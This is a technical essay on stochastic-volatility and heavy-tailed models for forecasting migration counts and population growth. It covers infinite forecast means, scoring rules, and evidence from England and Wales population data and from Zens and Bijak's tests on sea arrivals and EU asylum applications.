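excess kurtosis = 3Var(V) / (E[V])²

If the weekly variances are independent, calm and turbulent weeks average out, and the excess kurtosis falls in proportion to 1/k. If the variance never changes state, V is either k times the low variance or k times the high one, and the excess kurtosis does not fall as k grows. The two-state example falls between these cases because its calm and turbulent spells persist, with a correlation of 0.875 between one week's variance and the next.

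| Length of the change | Independent variances | Correlation 0.875 | State never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 weeks | 0.75 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 12 weeks | 0.25 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 26 weeks | 0.12 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 52 weeks | 0.06 | 0.74 | 3 |

Student-t innovations with six degrees of freedom have an excess kurtosis of 3 and independent variances, so they follow the first column. A Student-t model and an SV model can therefore forecast similar tails for next week but very different tails for next quarter. After 12 weeks, the Student-t forecast is almost normal, while the SV forecast still has more than half of its initial excess kurtosis.

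These figures assume that the forecaster doesn't know the current state. For one who does, the excess kurtosis rises at first. Between a one-week change and a 12-week change, it rises from 1.4 to 1.6 if this week is calm and from 0.2 to 0.6 if this week is turbulent. Next week's variance is nearly certain because spells last, but the flow may change state over a season, and this uncertainty adds to the kurtosis. Eventually the averaging outweighs this effect, and the excess kurtosis falls towards zero from either starting state.

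### When the log-variance is a random walk

The averaging argument holds only if the variance returns to a long-run level. Many modellers instead set φ = 1, so h moves each week by a normal step with variance q and is never pulled back. Zhang and colleagues call this form of the SV model "probably one of the simplest".

A forecaster who knows this week's h faces j steps of uncertainty about its value in j weeks. The variance of h is then jq, and by the formula for a normal log-variance the innovation in that week has

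kurtosis = 3exp(jq)

This grows exponentially with the horizon. With mean reversion, the variance of h levels off at s² and the kurtosis at 3exp(s²). In the table below, the first two models have the same weekly noise in h (standard deviation 0.26) and differ only in φ.

| Weeks ahead | φ = 0.95 | φ = 1, same noise | φ = 1, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
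| 12 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 26 | 5.7 | 17 | 40 |
| 52 | 6.0 | 101 | 544 |

The choice between 0.95 and 1 hardly matters for the first month, but a year ahead 0.95 gives a moderately heavy tail and 1 gives an absurdly heavy one. A few hundred weeks of data may well not be enough to tell which value is right, because each shock carries so little information about h.

The figures are for the innovation in a single future week. The total change over the first 12 weeks has a lower kurtosis, about 5.2 when q = 0.1, because it includes the earlier innovations, whose variances are less uncertain. The random walk also raises the average variance by a factor of exp(jq/2). With q = 0.1 this is 1.8 after 12 weeks and 13 after a year, so long forecasts become wider as well as heavier-tailed. This may partly explain why some six-month forecasts of asylum applications, discussed below, were too wide.

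### From the log-intensity back to a count

Converting the log-intensity back into a count adds Poisson noise. At an expected count of 1,000, this noise has a standard deviation of about 32, or 3% of the count. If the innovations have an SD of 0.2, it raises the relative standard deviation from 20% to only 20.2%. At an expected count of 25, the two sources of variation are equal, and at 10 the Poisson noise is larger and hides most of the heavy tail in the innovations. The choice of innovation distribution therefore matters most on busy routes.

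The exponential also stretches increases and compresses decreases. If the log-intensity has no trend, the median forecast stays at the current level, but the mean rises above it. With a known constant weekly variance of 0.04 and a current expected count of 1,000, the mean is 1,000 × exp(0.04/2) = 1,020 after a week, 1,270 after 12 weeks and 2,830 after a year.

With a changing variance, the mean can be infinite. The table compares one-week forecasts from four models, each with an average variance of 0.04. The last three also each have a kurtosis of 6. The SV forecast uses the long-run distribution of h, and the table leaves out the small Poisson noise.

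| Innovation | Median | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | 1,000 | 1,590 | 1,860 | 1,020 |
| Two-state variance | 1,000 | 1,770 | 2,440 | 1,020 |
| Student-t, six degrees of freedom | 1,000 | 1,670 | 2,340 | Infinite |
| SV with normal log-variance | 1,000 | 1,710 | 2,410 | Infinite |

The two-state model has the highest quantiles of the four, but its mean is finite and ordinary. An infinite mean therefore doesn't help a planner decide how many places to prepare, because it comes from parts of the distribution far beyond the 99.9% quantile.

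### Why the mean is infinite

Suppose the current expected count is λ. For a given innovation variance v, the mean forecast for next week is λ·exp(v/2). Under SV, v = exp(h), so the mean forecast is λ times the average of exp(exp(h)/2) over a normal distribution for h. The normal density falls as exp(−(h − m)²/(2s²)), where m and s² are now the mean and variance of the forecast for h. As h increases, exp(h)/2 eventually outgrows any quadratic, so the product of exp(exp(h)/2) and the density rises without limit. The mean forecast is therefore infinite even one week ahead, for any positive variance of h and any φ.

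With Student-t innovations, the mean count is infinite for any number of degrees of freedom. The density of e falls only as a power of e, while the count grows as exp(e), which outgrows any power.

Pajor (2009), in *A Note on Option Pricing with the Use of Discrete-Time Stochastic Volatility*, shows that tomorrow's share price has an infinite expectation under SV with a normal log-variance, and notes the same for Student-t shocks. Economists had met this problem earlier in the theory of choice, where a common measure of a consumer's welfare depends on the average of an exponential of log consumption. Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) calls the existence of this average "fragile" to changes in the distributions or in prior information. According to *On the stability of the CRRA utility under high degrees of uncertainty* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2011), Geweke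 showed that the average does not exist under a Student-t distribution, and may not exist under a lognormal one when people learn the parameters from data.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, modeled a Bayesian who knows that the growth of log consumption is normal but must learn its variance. After any finite number of observations, the Bayesian's forecast is a Student-t, and a sure unit of future consumption has infinite value in the model. More data bring the forecast closer to a normal distribution at every point, but the far tail remains a power law.

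Weitzman's result also applies to constant-variance forecasts of flows. After 494 weeks of data, the forecast from Zens and Bijak's constant-variance model is almost normal, but it still has the power-law tail of a Student-t, so the mean count is infinite. An infinite mean is therefore not a reason to prefer a constant variance to SV, unless the forecaster treats the constant variance as known.

### Caps, mean reversion and other repairs

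A modeller can make the mean finite by excluding very high variances, but the result can depend very strongly on the limit. Suppose a one-week SV forecast starts from a count of 1,000, with a median innovation SD of 0.2 and a variance of 0.34 for next week's h, as in the earlier example of a forecaster who has to estimate h. Discarding all cases in which the SD exceeds 14 gives a mean of 1,025, as does any lower limit well above 0.2. A limit of 15 gives a mean of about 1,250, and a limit of 16 gives about 38 million.

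With an SD of 14 on the log scale, a typical week multiplies or divides the flow by about a million. The model gives such weeks a chance of less than one in 10⁴⁷. The mean is infinite only because of them, so a forecaster can reasonably report 1,025 as the mean of a truncated forecast.

No flow can exceed the world's population of about eight billion, and capping the forecast there also works at this horizon. With this cap, the mean of the Student-t forecast in the table is again 1,020, and outcomes between a few thousand and eight billion add less than one arrival to it.

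At long horizons the cap can determine the mean, though it barely affects the median and the usual quantiles. For example, when the log-variance is a random walk, q = 0.1 and the SD is 0.2 this week, the innovation in week 52 alone can carry paths to the cap. If the cap is one million, those paths add about 650 to the mean. If it is eight billion, they add nearly half a million, although fewer than one path in 10,000 reaches it. Weitzman makes the same point about climate policy, where a bound on the possible damage makes the calculation finite but the result then depends heavily on the bound.

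Mean reversion in h doesn't make the mean finite. Pajor's result holds with φ below 1, because next week's h still has a normal distribution. Mean reversion in the log-intensity doesn't help either, since the new innovation still enters in full. Mean reversion that strengthens as volatility rises does help. Carr and Willems (2019), in *A lognormal type stochastic volatility model with quadratic drift*, built a continuous-time model of share prices with this property and show that the strengthening is crucial for avoiding infinite moments.

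Pajor considers another way to make the mean finite, common in option pricing, which is to subtract half the variance, v/2, from the expected log change each week. This cancels the factor exp(v/2). But with an SD of 0.2, the median forecast for a flow of people would fall by 2% a week, to about a third of its starting level after a year. Zens and Bijak's log changes centre on zero, so their data don't support such a decline.

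Ñíguez and colleagues instead change the distribution of the logarithm, multiplying a normal density by a polynomial. This can also give a kurtosis of 6 with a finite mean (1,020 in the setting above). But the far tail is then nearly normal, so the chance of a change beyond 8 SD is below one in a trillion, compared with one in 25,000 under SV. A forecaster who adopts this distribution to get a finite mean loses most of the protection against very large shocks.

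### What an infinite mean does to forecast scores

Forecasters usually compute the mean and the scores from simulated draws. Any finite set of draws has a finite average, so the simulated mean can look ordinary even when the true mean is infinite. Pajor forecast the payoffs of options on a Warsaw share index with 100,000 draws from two SV models, one with an infinite expected payoff and one with the half-variance correction. For one option with 31 trading days to run, the simulated mean was 624 under the first model and 561 under the second. She concludes that simulated averages cannot approximate the expected payoff when it is infinite. The quantiles from the same draws do not have this problem.

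The exact CRPS of these forecasts is also infinite, though an infinite mean doesn't prove it. For x above the outcome, the CRPS adds up the squared probability that the count exceeds x. If that probability falls as x^(−0.8), the mean is infinite but the CRPS is finite, because the squared probability falls as x^(−1.6). The CRPS is infinite if the probability falls more slowly than x^(−1/2).

On the count scale, both models with infinite means meet this condition. A count exceeds x when the innovation exceeds ln(x/λ), so the count's tail is the innovation's tail evaluated at ln(x/λ). For large x, the Student-t tail becomes a power of ln x, and the SV tail found by Breidt and Davis becomes roughly exp(−2(ln ln x)²/s²), where s² is the forecast variance of h. Both tails and their squares fall more slowly than any power of x.

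The CRPS is infinite only because of the tail at extremely large counts. For the Student-t forecast in the table, the far tail adds less than one arrival to the CRPS until the count reaches about 10²⁷. A CRPS computed from simulated draws is therefore in effect the score of a forecast with a very high cap, and it can still rank models sensibly at short horizons. But at a one-year horizon with a random-walk log-variance, a few enormous draws can dominate the score, and two runs of the same model may give quite different results.

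The log score, the pinball loss at a fixed level and the weighted interval score avoid the problem because none of them sums over the far tail. To score the whole distribution, a forecaster can apply the CRPS to the logarithm of the count plus one. This keeps the score finite under both SV with a normal log-variance and the Student-t models here, and adding one keeps the logarithm defined in weeks with no arrivals. On that scale, a forecast of 200 for an outcome of 100 is penalized about as much as a forecast of 2,000 for an outcome of 1,000, so the score suits a planner who cares about proportional errors better than one who cares about the number of missing beds.

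## Evidence from a long record: population growth in England and Wales, 1841–2007

A ten-year record may include only a few volatile periods, but national population totals go back much further. In *Integrating uncertainty in time series population forecasts*, Abel, Bijak and colleagues (2013) compared constant-variance models, SV models and models whose variance changes only occasionally, using annual figures for England and Wales from 1841 to 2007.

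### Changes in the growth rate

The population rose from 15.8 million to 53.9 million over the period. Abel and colleagues modelled the change in the annual growth rate from one year to the next. If the population grows by 0.5% in one year and 0.7% in the next, the change is 0.2 percentage points. They used changes because the growth rate has no stable average. It was high until about 1910, low between the wars, high again in the baby boom of the 1950s and early 1960s, and low around 1980.

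The growth rate replaces the log-intensity used in the count models. Poisson noise is negligible in a population this large, so nearly all the variation comes from the innovations.

Even without a model, the changes look uneven. The growth rate changed by 0.15 to 0.61 percentage points each year from 1847 to 1851, but by no more than 0.15 points each year from 2002 to 2006.

### The 27 models

Abel and colleagues combined nine specifications of the mean with three of the variance. In the simplest specification of the mean, the growth rate follows a random walk, so past changes don't help predict the next one. The other eight are autoregressions, in which the next change depends on the last one, the last two, and so on up to the last eight.

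The first option for the variance keeps it constant. The second is SV, with the same equation for the log-variance h as in the count model but with years in place of weeks. The third is the random variance shift model, which Abel and colleagues adapted from a 1993 model by McCulloch and Tsay. It keeps the standard deviation σ_t fixed for long stretches and then changes it abruptly:

σ_t = σ_(t−1) with probability 1 − ε

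σ_t = exp(β_t)·σ_(t−1) with probability ε, where β_t ~ N(0, λ²)

In the simplest version, the estimates are ε = 0.034 and λ = 1.3, so a shift happens about once in 29 years, and a shift of one λ multiplies or divides the standard deviation by 3.7. After a shift, the standard deviation has no tendency to return to its earlier level.

### Posterior model probabilities

To compare the models, Abel and colleagues computed the marginal likelihood of each one. This is the probability density that model m gives to the whole observed series y, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters θ:

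f(y | m) = ∫ f(y | θ, m) f(θ | m) dθ

Each of the 27 models had the same prior probability, 1/27. By Bayes' theorem, a model's posterior probability is therefore its marginal likelihood divided by the sum of all 27 marginal likelihoods. The marginal likelihood is an integral with no simple solution for these models, so Abel and colleagues approximated it from simulated draws using bridge sampling.

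The log marginal likelihood is also the total log score of a model's one-year-ahead forecasts, because the marginal likelihood is the product of the densities the model gives to each observation once the earlier ones are known. A model with unnecessary parameters tends to score worse because it spreads its probability over many kinds of series that never occurred. All 27 models were scored on the same 157 changes, since the longest autoregression needs eight earlier values to start.

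The simplest SV model had a posterior probability of 0.828. The SV model with one autoregressive term had 0.126, and the other SV models accounted for the rest. Every constant-variance model had a probability of 0.000 to three decimal places, so the probability density of the data was at least 1,600 times as high under the simplest SV model as under any of them.

The variance-shift models also had probabilities of 0.000, but they did far better than models with a constant variance. When Abel and colleagues left out the SV models, two variance-shift models had a combined probability of 0.998. The evidence against a constant variance therefore doesn't depend on the particular SV equation.

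Posterior model probabilities can depend heavily on the priors, even when the parameter estimates hardly do. In this comparison, all three types of model have the same very vague prior on the level of the variance, so its effect largely cancels. The vague prior on the noise in h probably counts against SV, because it spreads probability over many implausible values. *What Do Bayesian Methods Offer Population Forecasters* (Abel, Bijak and colleagues, 2010) reports an earlier version of the analysis, with other priors and 18 models, none of which included variance shifts. The results also favoured SV, with a probability of 0.793 for the simplest SV model and close to zero for every constant-variance model.

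### A constant variance also distorts the mean

In the working paper, when only constant-variance models are compared, the autoregression with three terms ranks first at 0.554, while the simple random walk gets 0.046. The three coefficients are −0.24, −0.28 and −0.22, so a rise in the growth rate tends to be followed by a partial fall. Under stochastic volatility, the same coefficients shrink to −0.06, −0.15 and −0.14, and the random walk ranks first.

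A likely reason is that wars and epidemics produce large falls followed by large rebounds. A constant-variance fit gives these swings the same weight as other observations, so they dominate the estimates. An SV fit gives them less weight because the variance was high when they happened.

Allowing for stochastic volatility (SV) can change the best guess as well as the interval. A forecaster who considered only constant-variance models and used a standard selection criterion would have chosen an autoregression with five terms, whose mean forecast for 2033 is 61.4 million people. The median of the forecast averaged over all 18 models was 64.0 million, and Abel and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the SV models. But these models included a drift, a constant yearly addition to the growth rate, which was estimated to be slightly positive under SV and slightly negative under constant variance.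 The 2013 models have no drift, and their median forecasts with and without SV are very close.

### How heavy the estimated tail is

For the simplest SV model, the posterior mean is 0.917 for the persistence φ and 0.673 for σ_ξ, the standard deviation of the noise in the log-variance h. (Abel and colleagues call these parameters ψ_1 and τ.) At that persistence, a rise in h takes about eight years to shrink by half. The long-run variance of h is 0.673²/(1 − 0.917²) = 2.85, so the kurtosis, by the formula for a normal log-variance, is 3exp(2.85), or about 52.

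That number is only indicative. The posterior standard deviation of φ is 0.069, and with σ_ξ unchanged, lowering φ by that much gives a kurtosis of 15, while raising it by the same amount gives 36 million. The true uncertainty is probably smaller than this, because higher persistence usually goes with less noise, but no single figure summarises it well. The average kurtosis over the whole posterior is infinite under these priors. The posterior means of the other eight SV models imply values between 33 and 51. Together, these results suggest that the tail is much heavier than a normal one, though its exact weight remains uncertain.

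For a forecaster who knew this year's h exactly, the kurtosis of next year's innovation would be only 3exp(0.673²), or 4.7.

### Why SV made the forecast narrower

The simplest SV model gave a narrower forecast of the growth rate in 2032 than the simplest constant-variance model, although one might expect it to be wider. The distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile was 0.023 (2.3 percentage points) in the SV model, compared with 0.028 in the constant-variance model.

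The constant-variance figure follows from the working paper's estimate of 0.00215 for the standard deviation of the yearly innovations. Over 25 years, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 5, to about 0.0108. The middle 80% of a normal distribution spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the interval is 0.028 wide. This calculation assumes that every future year will be as volatile as the average for 1850 to 2006.

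Abel and colleagues attribute the narrower SV range to recent low volatility. Estimated volatility was highest during the wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic and lowest in 2001. An SV forecast starts from the low recent level and gradually returns to the long-run level. The shape of the distribution probably also contributes. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal distribution lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, and a changing variance makes outcomes in that region rarer.

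The forecast for the 2032 population, averaged over all 27 models, still had long tails. Its median was 62.9 million, its 60% interval was 9.0 million people wide, and its 80% interval was 16.4 million wide. A normal distribution with the same 60% interval would have an 80% interval only 13.7 million wide, so a planner who looked only at the 60% interval would miss much of the risk.

Much of the forecast's width comes from the possibility that volatility will rise again. In the working paper, Abel and colleagues repeated the forecast with volatility held at its 2006 level. The width of the 60% interval for 2033 fell from 10.5 million to 6.8 million, and the median stayed the same. The official low and high projections fell at about the 24th and 77th percentiles of the full forecast, so under that forecast the population had nearly an even chance of ending up outside them.

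The variance-shift model gave a much narrower range, 0.010, for the 2032 growth rate. With shifts occurring at a rate of 0.034 a year, there is a 42% chance of none in 25 years, in which case volatility stays low. Under SV with φ = 0.917, by contrast, about 89% of the gap between the current log-variance and its long-run level should close in that time.

### Forecasts from earlier dates

Abel and colleagues also refitted all 27 models to data ending in 1900, 1925, 1950 and 1975. The table shows the models' total posterior probability for each type of variance. Each type includes nine models, so each has a prior probability of one third.

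| Data end in | Constant variance | SV | Variance shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 1925 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1950 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1975 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2007 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the data up to 1900, the best single model was the simplest SV model, with a probability of 0.251, but the variance-shift models did better as a group. About 50 annual changes had reduced the probability of a constant variance from 0.33 to 0.14, which is weak evidence against it. Adding the next 25 years, which included the First World War and the influenza pandemic, reduced that probability to practically zero.

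For each starting date, Abel and colleagues compared the next 25 years of growth rates with the forecast averaged over all the models. Several outcomes fell in the tails of the forecast made from 1900, and the researchers concluded that it may have understated the uncertainty. Nothing in the data before 1900 resembled the turbulence that followed. An SV model allows for more turbulence than a constant-variance model, but it still estimates the amount from past data.

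The forecasts from 1925 and 1950 were much wider, because the data now included the pandemic and one or both of the wars. Growth fell sharply just after the 1950 forecast began, yet the first outcome was still above the 5th percentile. In the forecast from 1975, all the outcomes stayed between the 30th and 70th percentiles, which suggests that it was too wide.

Abel and colleagues then repeated the exercise without the SV models, so that variance shifts dominated. The new forecasts were wider than the SV ones when starting in 1925 and 1950, after periods of high volatility, and narrower when starting in 1975, after a period of low volatility. Abel and colleagues judged the new 1975 forecast better calibrated than the one based mainly on SV. It did well because volatility stayed low after 1975, but a forecaster in 1900 who assumed that recent volatility would continue would have been badly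 wrong.

The working paper's refits to data ending in 1977, 1987 and 1997 exposed a different weakness: SV did not correct a large error in the centre of the forecast. The 1977 refit gave a median forecast of 37.6 million for the population in 2033, about 16 million below the level already reached by 2007. Growth had been slowing, and the drift term projected that slowdown forward. The intervals were nevertheless wide enough that the observed growth rates stayed below the 90th percentile of each forecast.

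### What one series can establish

For this series, the comparison rules out normal innovations with a constant variance about as firmly as a statistical comparison can. It is less informative about why they fail, because none of the 27 models has Student-t innovations, so the posterior probabilities alone can't separate heavy tails from volatility clustering. The evidence for clustering comes from the estimate of φ, which is about 13 posterior standard deviations above zero.

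The best fit also doesn't guarantee the best long-range forecast. The marginal likelihood measures how much probability a model gave to each year's outcome one year ahead, over the whole record, including the turbulent years. A planner in 1975 needed a 25-year forecast from a calm start, and the variance-shift models seem to have provided a better one, even though their posterior probability was practically zero. But this was a single path of the growth rate, and its 25 outcomes depend on each other, so they count as far fewer than 25 independent tests. The four starting dates together provide only four such paths.

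Much of the evidence for SV comes from two wars and a pandemic, which some forecasters would treat as outliers. Estimated volatility also declined through most of the period. The SV model treats that decline as a random movement that will reverse, while someone who credits it to lasting changes such as better public health would expect volatility to stay low. The fit is compatible with both interpretations.

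A national growth rate is also much smoother than most migration flows. In *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration*, Bijak, Disney and colleagues tested several methods on migration to and from the United Kingdom and found that no single method suited all the flows. Their standard time-series models all assumed normal errors with constant variance, so they didn't test stochastic volatility, but their finding is a good reason not to assume that a ranking of methods on one series will hold for another.

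## Forecast tests on sea crossings and asylum applications

Weekly and monthly migration data allow hundreds of short forecasts, whereas the record for England and Wales offered only four starting dates for long ones. Zens and Bijak ran such short forecasts for sea arrivals and later for asylum applications in the European Union (EU). Their two studies directly test whether letting the variance change over time improves forecasts of migration flows.

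### One week ahead in Italy and the English Channel

The Italian series covers 494 weeks, from autumn 2015 to March 2025. Zens and Bijak also use 376 weeks of small-boat arrivals across the Channel to the United Kingdom (UK), starting in January 2018. The UK numbers are smaller, with a median of 152 arrivals a week and a maximum of 3,564, and they start near zero.

Zens and Bijak tested the models on the last 250 weeks of each series, from June 2020 on. For each week, they fitted the models only to earlier weeks (244 for Italy, 126 for the Channel), forecast one week ahead, and moved the window forward by a week. Their main results are for forecasts that assume the route is open and exclude weeks with no arrivals, which leaves 247 weeks for Italy and 222 for the Channel. The counts in the last two columns below were calculated from the published coverage.

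| Route and innovation | Log score | 95% coverage | 99% coverage | Weeks above 99% quantile | Weeks at or below 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, constant variance | −2144.4 | 93.1% | 98.0% | 5 | 5 |
| Italy, Student-t | −2138.3 | 93.1% | 98.4% | 4 | 3 |
| Italy, mixture | −2135.9 | 93.5% | 98.4% | 4 | 3 |
| Italy, SV | −2121.4 | 95.5% | 99.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Channel, constant variance | −1726.1 | 91.4% | 97.3% | 6 | 5 |
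| Channel, Student-t | −1725.2 | 91.4% | 97.7% | 5 | 3 |
| Channel, mixture | −1724.8 | 91.9% | 97.3% | 6 | 5 |
| Channel, SV | −1721.4 | 93.2% | 98.6% | 3 | 2 |

SV has the best log score on both routes. In Italy it beats the constant-variance model by 23.0 over 247 weeks, which means it gave about 10% more probability to the outcome in an average week. Compounded over all the weeks, this makes the whole run of outcomes about nine billion times as probable under SV. On the Channel the gain is 4.7, or about 2% a week.

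In Italy, the Student-t and the mixture close only 27% and 37% of the gap between constant variance and SV. Large shocks don't cluster in either model, so most of the gain requires a variance that persists from week to week.

The four models' central forecasts are about equally accurate, so the whole gain from SV lies in the spread of the forecasts. For Italy, Zens and Bijak report root mean square errors between 7.562 and 7.565 on a logarithmic scale for all four models. If these are logarithms of the error, as their size suggests, each model's error is about 1,925 arrivals, more than the average weekly flow. The correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.37 on both routes.

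### How firm the log-score result is

For Italy, the gains from stochastic volatility build up throughout the test period and are largest at turbulent times such as early 2022. For the Channel, the gains are smaller and intermittent. Zens and Bijak still call them substantial, but add that longer series may change the conclusion.

The gains are reported without standard errors, but we can make a rough estimate. If the shocks are normal and the two models' forecast standard deviations differ by 20% in a typical week, the weekly difference in log score has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the total over the test period has a standard error of a little over 3. The Italian gain is about seven times that standard error, and the Channel gain is one and a half times. If the forecast standard deviations typically differ by 50%, the gains are only 3.7 and 0.8 standard errors. The Italian gain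 therefore looks reliable, but the Channel gain could easily be due to chance.

The Channel data may contain less information about volatility. The training windows are half as long as the Italian ones, and at the low counts of 2018, Poisson noise hides much of the variation in the log-intensity.

A fixed seasonal pattern in the variance, which is simpler than SV, might also account for some of the Italian gain. Zens and Bijak regressed their estimated log-variances on the month, the year and the height of the waves. In the Mediterranean, the log-variance is 1.03 lower in August than in January, so the typical shock is about 40% smaller. Month, year and wave height together explain 46% of the variation in log-variance there and 31% on the Channel. Zens and Bijak warn that even these figures are overconfident, because the regressions treat the estimated variances as if they were known exactly.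 None of the candidate models had a fixed seasonal pattern in the variance. Such a model would include the lower summer variance in advance, whereas with SV it has to be estimated each year from the shocks.

### Zeros matter more than the shape of the shocks

Zens and Bijak also tried a constant-variance model that treats every zero as a sign of low intensity. Its log score is −2180.4 in Italy and −1854.0 on the Channel, where 22% of weeks have no arrivals. These scores are 36 and 128 points lower than those of the constant-variance model that allows for blocked weeks. The 128-point difference on the Channel is 27 times the difference there between constant variance and SV.

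This model's 5% and 99% quantiles are both too low. No Channel outcome falls at or below the 5% quantile, because the false collapses inflate the variance, but ten exceed the 99% quantile, more than under any other model. A likely reason for the ten is that the forecast after a blocked week starts from an intensity near zero, so ordinary arrivals look like a surge.

Dropping all the zeros works nearly as well as modelling them if the test also leaves out weeks without arrivals, with a log score of −1726.6 on the Channel. When Zens and Bijak include those weeks, dropping the zeros scores −2026.3, against −1817.8 for the constant-variance model with the switch. Stochastic volatility still has the better log score over all 250 weeks, by 23.1 in Italy and 5.3 on the Channel.

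### What the exceedances can show

Zens and Bijak emphasize that SV's coverage stays close to nominal up to the 99% quantile. There are very few weeks behind that result.

If a forecast is correct, the number of exceedances follows a binomial distribution. In Italy the constant-variance model had 5 exceedances of its 99% quantile, against 2.5 expected. The probability of at least that many under a correct forecast is about 0.10, so this is weak evidence against a constant variance. On the Channel the model had 6, against 2.2 expected, and the corresponding probability is about 0.03. The stochastic volatility (SV) model had 2 exceedances in Italy and 3 on the Channel, so on each route it had three fewer weeks with an exceedance than the constant-variance model.

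The Channel result also depends on how the zeros are handled. When the forecast also covers blocked weeks, some of its probability moves to a count of zero and the 99% quantile drops slightly. SV then has 5 exceedances in 250 weeks and the constant-variance model has 6, compared with 2.5 expected. Two weeks that were just below SV's quantile are now above it, which removes most of SV's advantage over the constant-variance model.

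The lower tail is also useful because all four innovation distributions are symmetric, so a collapse is as informative about the size of shocks as a surge. Across both routes and both tails, a correct forecast should have about 9.4 outcomes outside its 1% and 99% quantiles. SV had 9, the Student-t 15, the mixture 18 and the constant-variance model 21. If the two routes are treated as independent, a correct forecast would have 21 or more such outcomes less than once in 1,000 tries. This is much stronger evidence against the constant-variance model than the upper tail alone gives, although planners care mainly about surges.

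It is harder to confirm that SV's tail is right. If the true chance of exceeding its 99% quantile were 2%, twice what it should be, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing five or fewer exceedances in these 469 weeks. At the 99.9% quantile we expect only about half an exceedance, so the test can't distinguish the models at the levels where they disagree most.

The log score provides most of the evidence because it uses every week, but it measures more than the tail. A model also scores better if it narrows its forecast in calm weeks, because it then gives more probability to ordinary outcomes. The Italian log scores show that the variance changes and persists, but they are less direct evidence about how often a once-in-five-years surge will come.

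### Monthly asylum applications in 27 countries

Zens and Bijak (2026), in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, forecast all 27 EU countries jointly, using monthly figures from January 2008 to February 2026. The log-intensity in each country is again a random walk, but its innovation now has two parts:

Δz_it = u_it + λ_i1·v_1t + … + λ_iQ·v_Qt

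Here u_it is country i's own shock in month t, such as a change in its asylum law. The v terms are shared shocks, or factors, such as a war or a pandemic. The loading λ measures how strongly a country responds to a factor, and it stays fixed.

When the variance of the shared shocks changes, so does the correlation between countries. For example, if two countries each have a loading of 0.1 on one shared factor and own shocks with a standard deviation of 0.2, their changes have a correlation of 0.2 when the factor's variance is 1 and 0.8 when it is 16. One would expect the higher correlation in a month when the same event affects every country.

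The series' own shocks can be normal with constant variance, Student-t or SV, and so can the factors. With one to six factors, that makes 9 × 6 = 54 models, and three more have no factors. Zens and Bijak fitted all 57 to windows of 113 months and forecast up to six months ahead from 100 successive starting points. The first month forecast was June 2017, so the refugee surge of 2015–16 is in the training data and the models were not tested on forecasting it.

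The tests used the log score, the CRPS, the pinball loss at the 95% quantile, and an upper-tail score that sums the pinball loss from the 90% to the 99.9% quantile. The benchmark was a constant-variance model with no shared factors. The reported results are for the best of the 57 models for each country and score.

In one-month-ahead forecasts, the best models on average cut the CRPS by about 10%, the 95% pinball loss by about 25% and the upper-tail score by about 23%. The reductions varied widely between countries. Pinball loss fell by 62% for France and 59% for Spain, but by only 2.5% for Finland. The median country's CRPS fell by 7.8%.

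SV was the best choice for the countries' own shocks in 25 of 27 countries under the CRPS, 26 under the log score, 20 under the 95% pinball loss and 18 under the upper-tail score. A third of the candidate models use SV for these shocks, so picking a model at random for each country would select SV in about nine countries.

Oddly, SV's lead is smallest on the score that concentrates on the upper tail. Student-t own shocks did best in four of the other nine countries, and constant-variance own shocks with SV or Student-t factors did best in the remaining five. So the best upper-tail model in every country had some source of heavy tails, though not always a changing variance in the country's own shocks. The upper-tail score also depends on a few extreme months, which makes its ranking of similar models noisier.

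Coverage was good one month ahead. On average, 94.8% of outcomes fell below the 95% quantile and 98.7% below the 99% quantile, counting an outcome equal to the quantile as half. The latter is equivalent to about 35 of 2,700 outcomes exceeding the 99% quantile, compared with an expected 27. Coverage was clearly poor for Hungary, where 11% of outcomes fell below the 1% quantile. Zens and Bijak attribute this to political decisions that nearly stopped applications there.

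### Picking the best of 57 on the data that scored them

Zens and Bijak used the same 100 forecasts to choose each country's best model and to measure its gain. Some of the 57 models will have done well in those months by luck, and the winner is more likely than the others to be one of them.

The size of this bias depends on how noisy the scores are. If 57 equally good models had independent errors in their measured gains, with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best would look about seven points better than it is. These models share data and structure, so their errors are strongly correlated and the true bias is smaller. If they were equivalent to ten independent models, the bias would be between four and five points. Selection could therefore explain all of the CRPS gains of 2.4% in Lithuania, 2.5% in Austria or 2.7% in Latvia, but not all of France's 35%.

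Zens and Bijak also note that in every country and under every score, at least one model improves on the benchmark. But the benchmark is one of the 57 candidates, so the best model can't do worse than it, and at least one of the other 56 was almost certain to do a little better.

The best model also changes with the score and the horizon. For Austria one month ahead, the model with SV own shocks and five Student-t factors has the best CRPS, while the one with constant-variance own shocks and two SV factors has the best pinball loss. At three months, the model with Student-t shocks throughout has the best CRPS. Zens and Bijak conclude that the best model depends on the country, the horizon and the user's costs. They may be right, but noise in 100 forecasts would produce the same pattern.

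Choosing a model on the first 50 starting points and scoring it on the last 50 would remove the bias. Reporting one fixed model for all countries, such as SV with no factors, would remove almost all of it. Zens and Bijak do neither, although they suggest averaging the models with time-varying weights in future work. The coverage figures have the same weakness because they come from the models with the best CRPS.

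### Changing variance or shared factors

The benchmark lacks both a changing variance and shared factors, so a gain over it could come from either. Zens and Bijak read the results as support for both. As evidence for the factors, they note that the best one-month models include at least one factor in 26 countries under the CRPS, 27 under the 95% pinball loss and 26 under the upper-tail score.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because 54 of the 57 candidates have factors, and a random choice would pick one of those in about 25.6 of 27 countries. Chance is a far less plausible explanation for the SV own shocks count under the CRPS, which is 25 when random choice would give nine.

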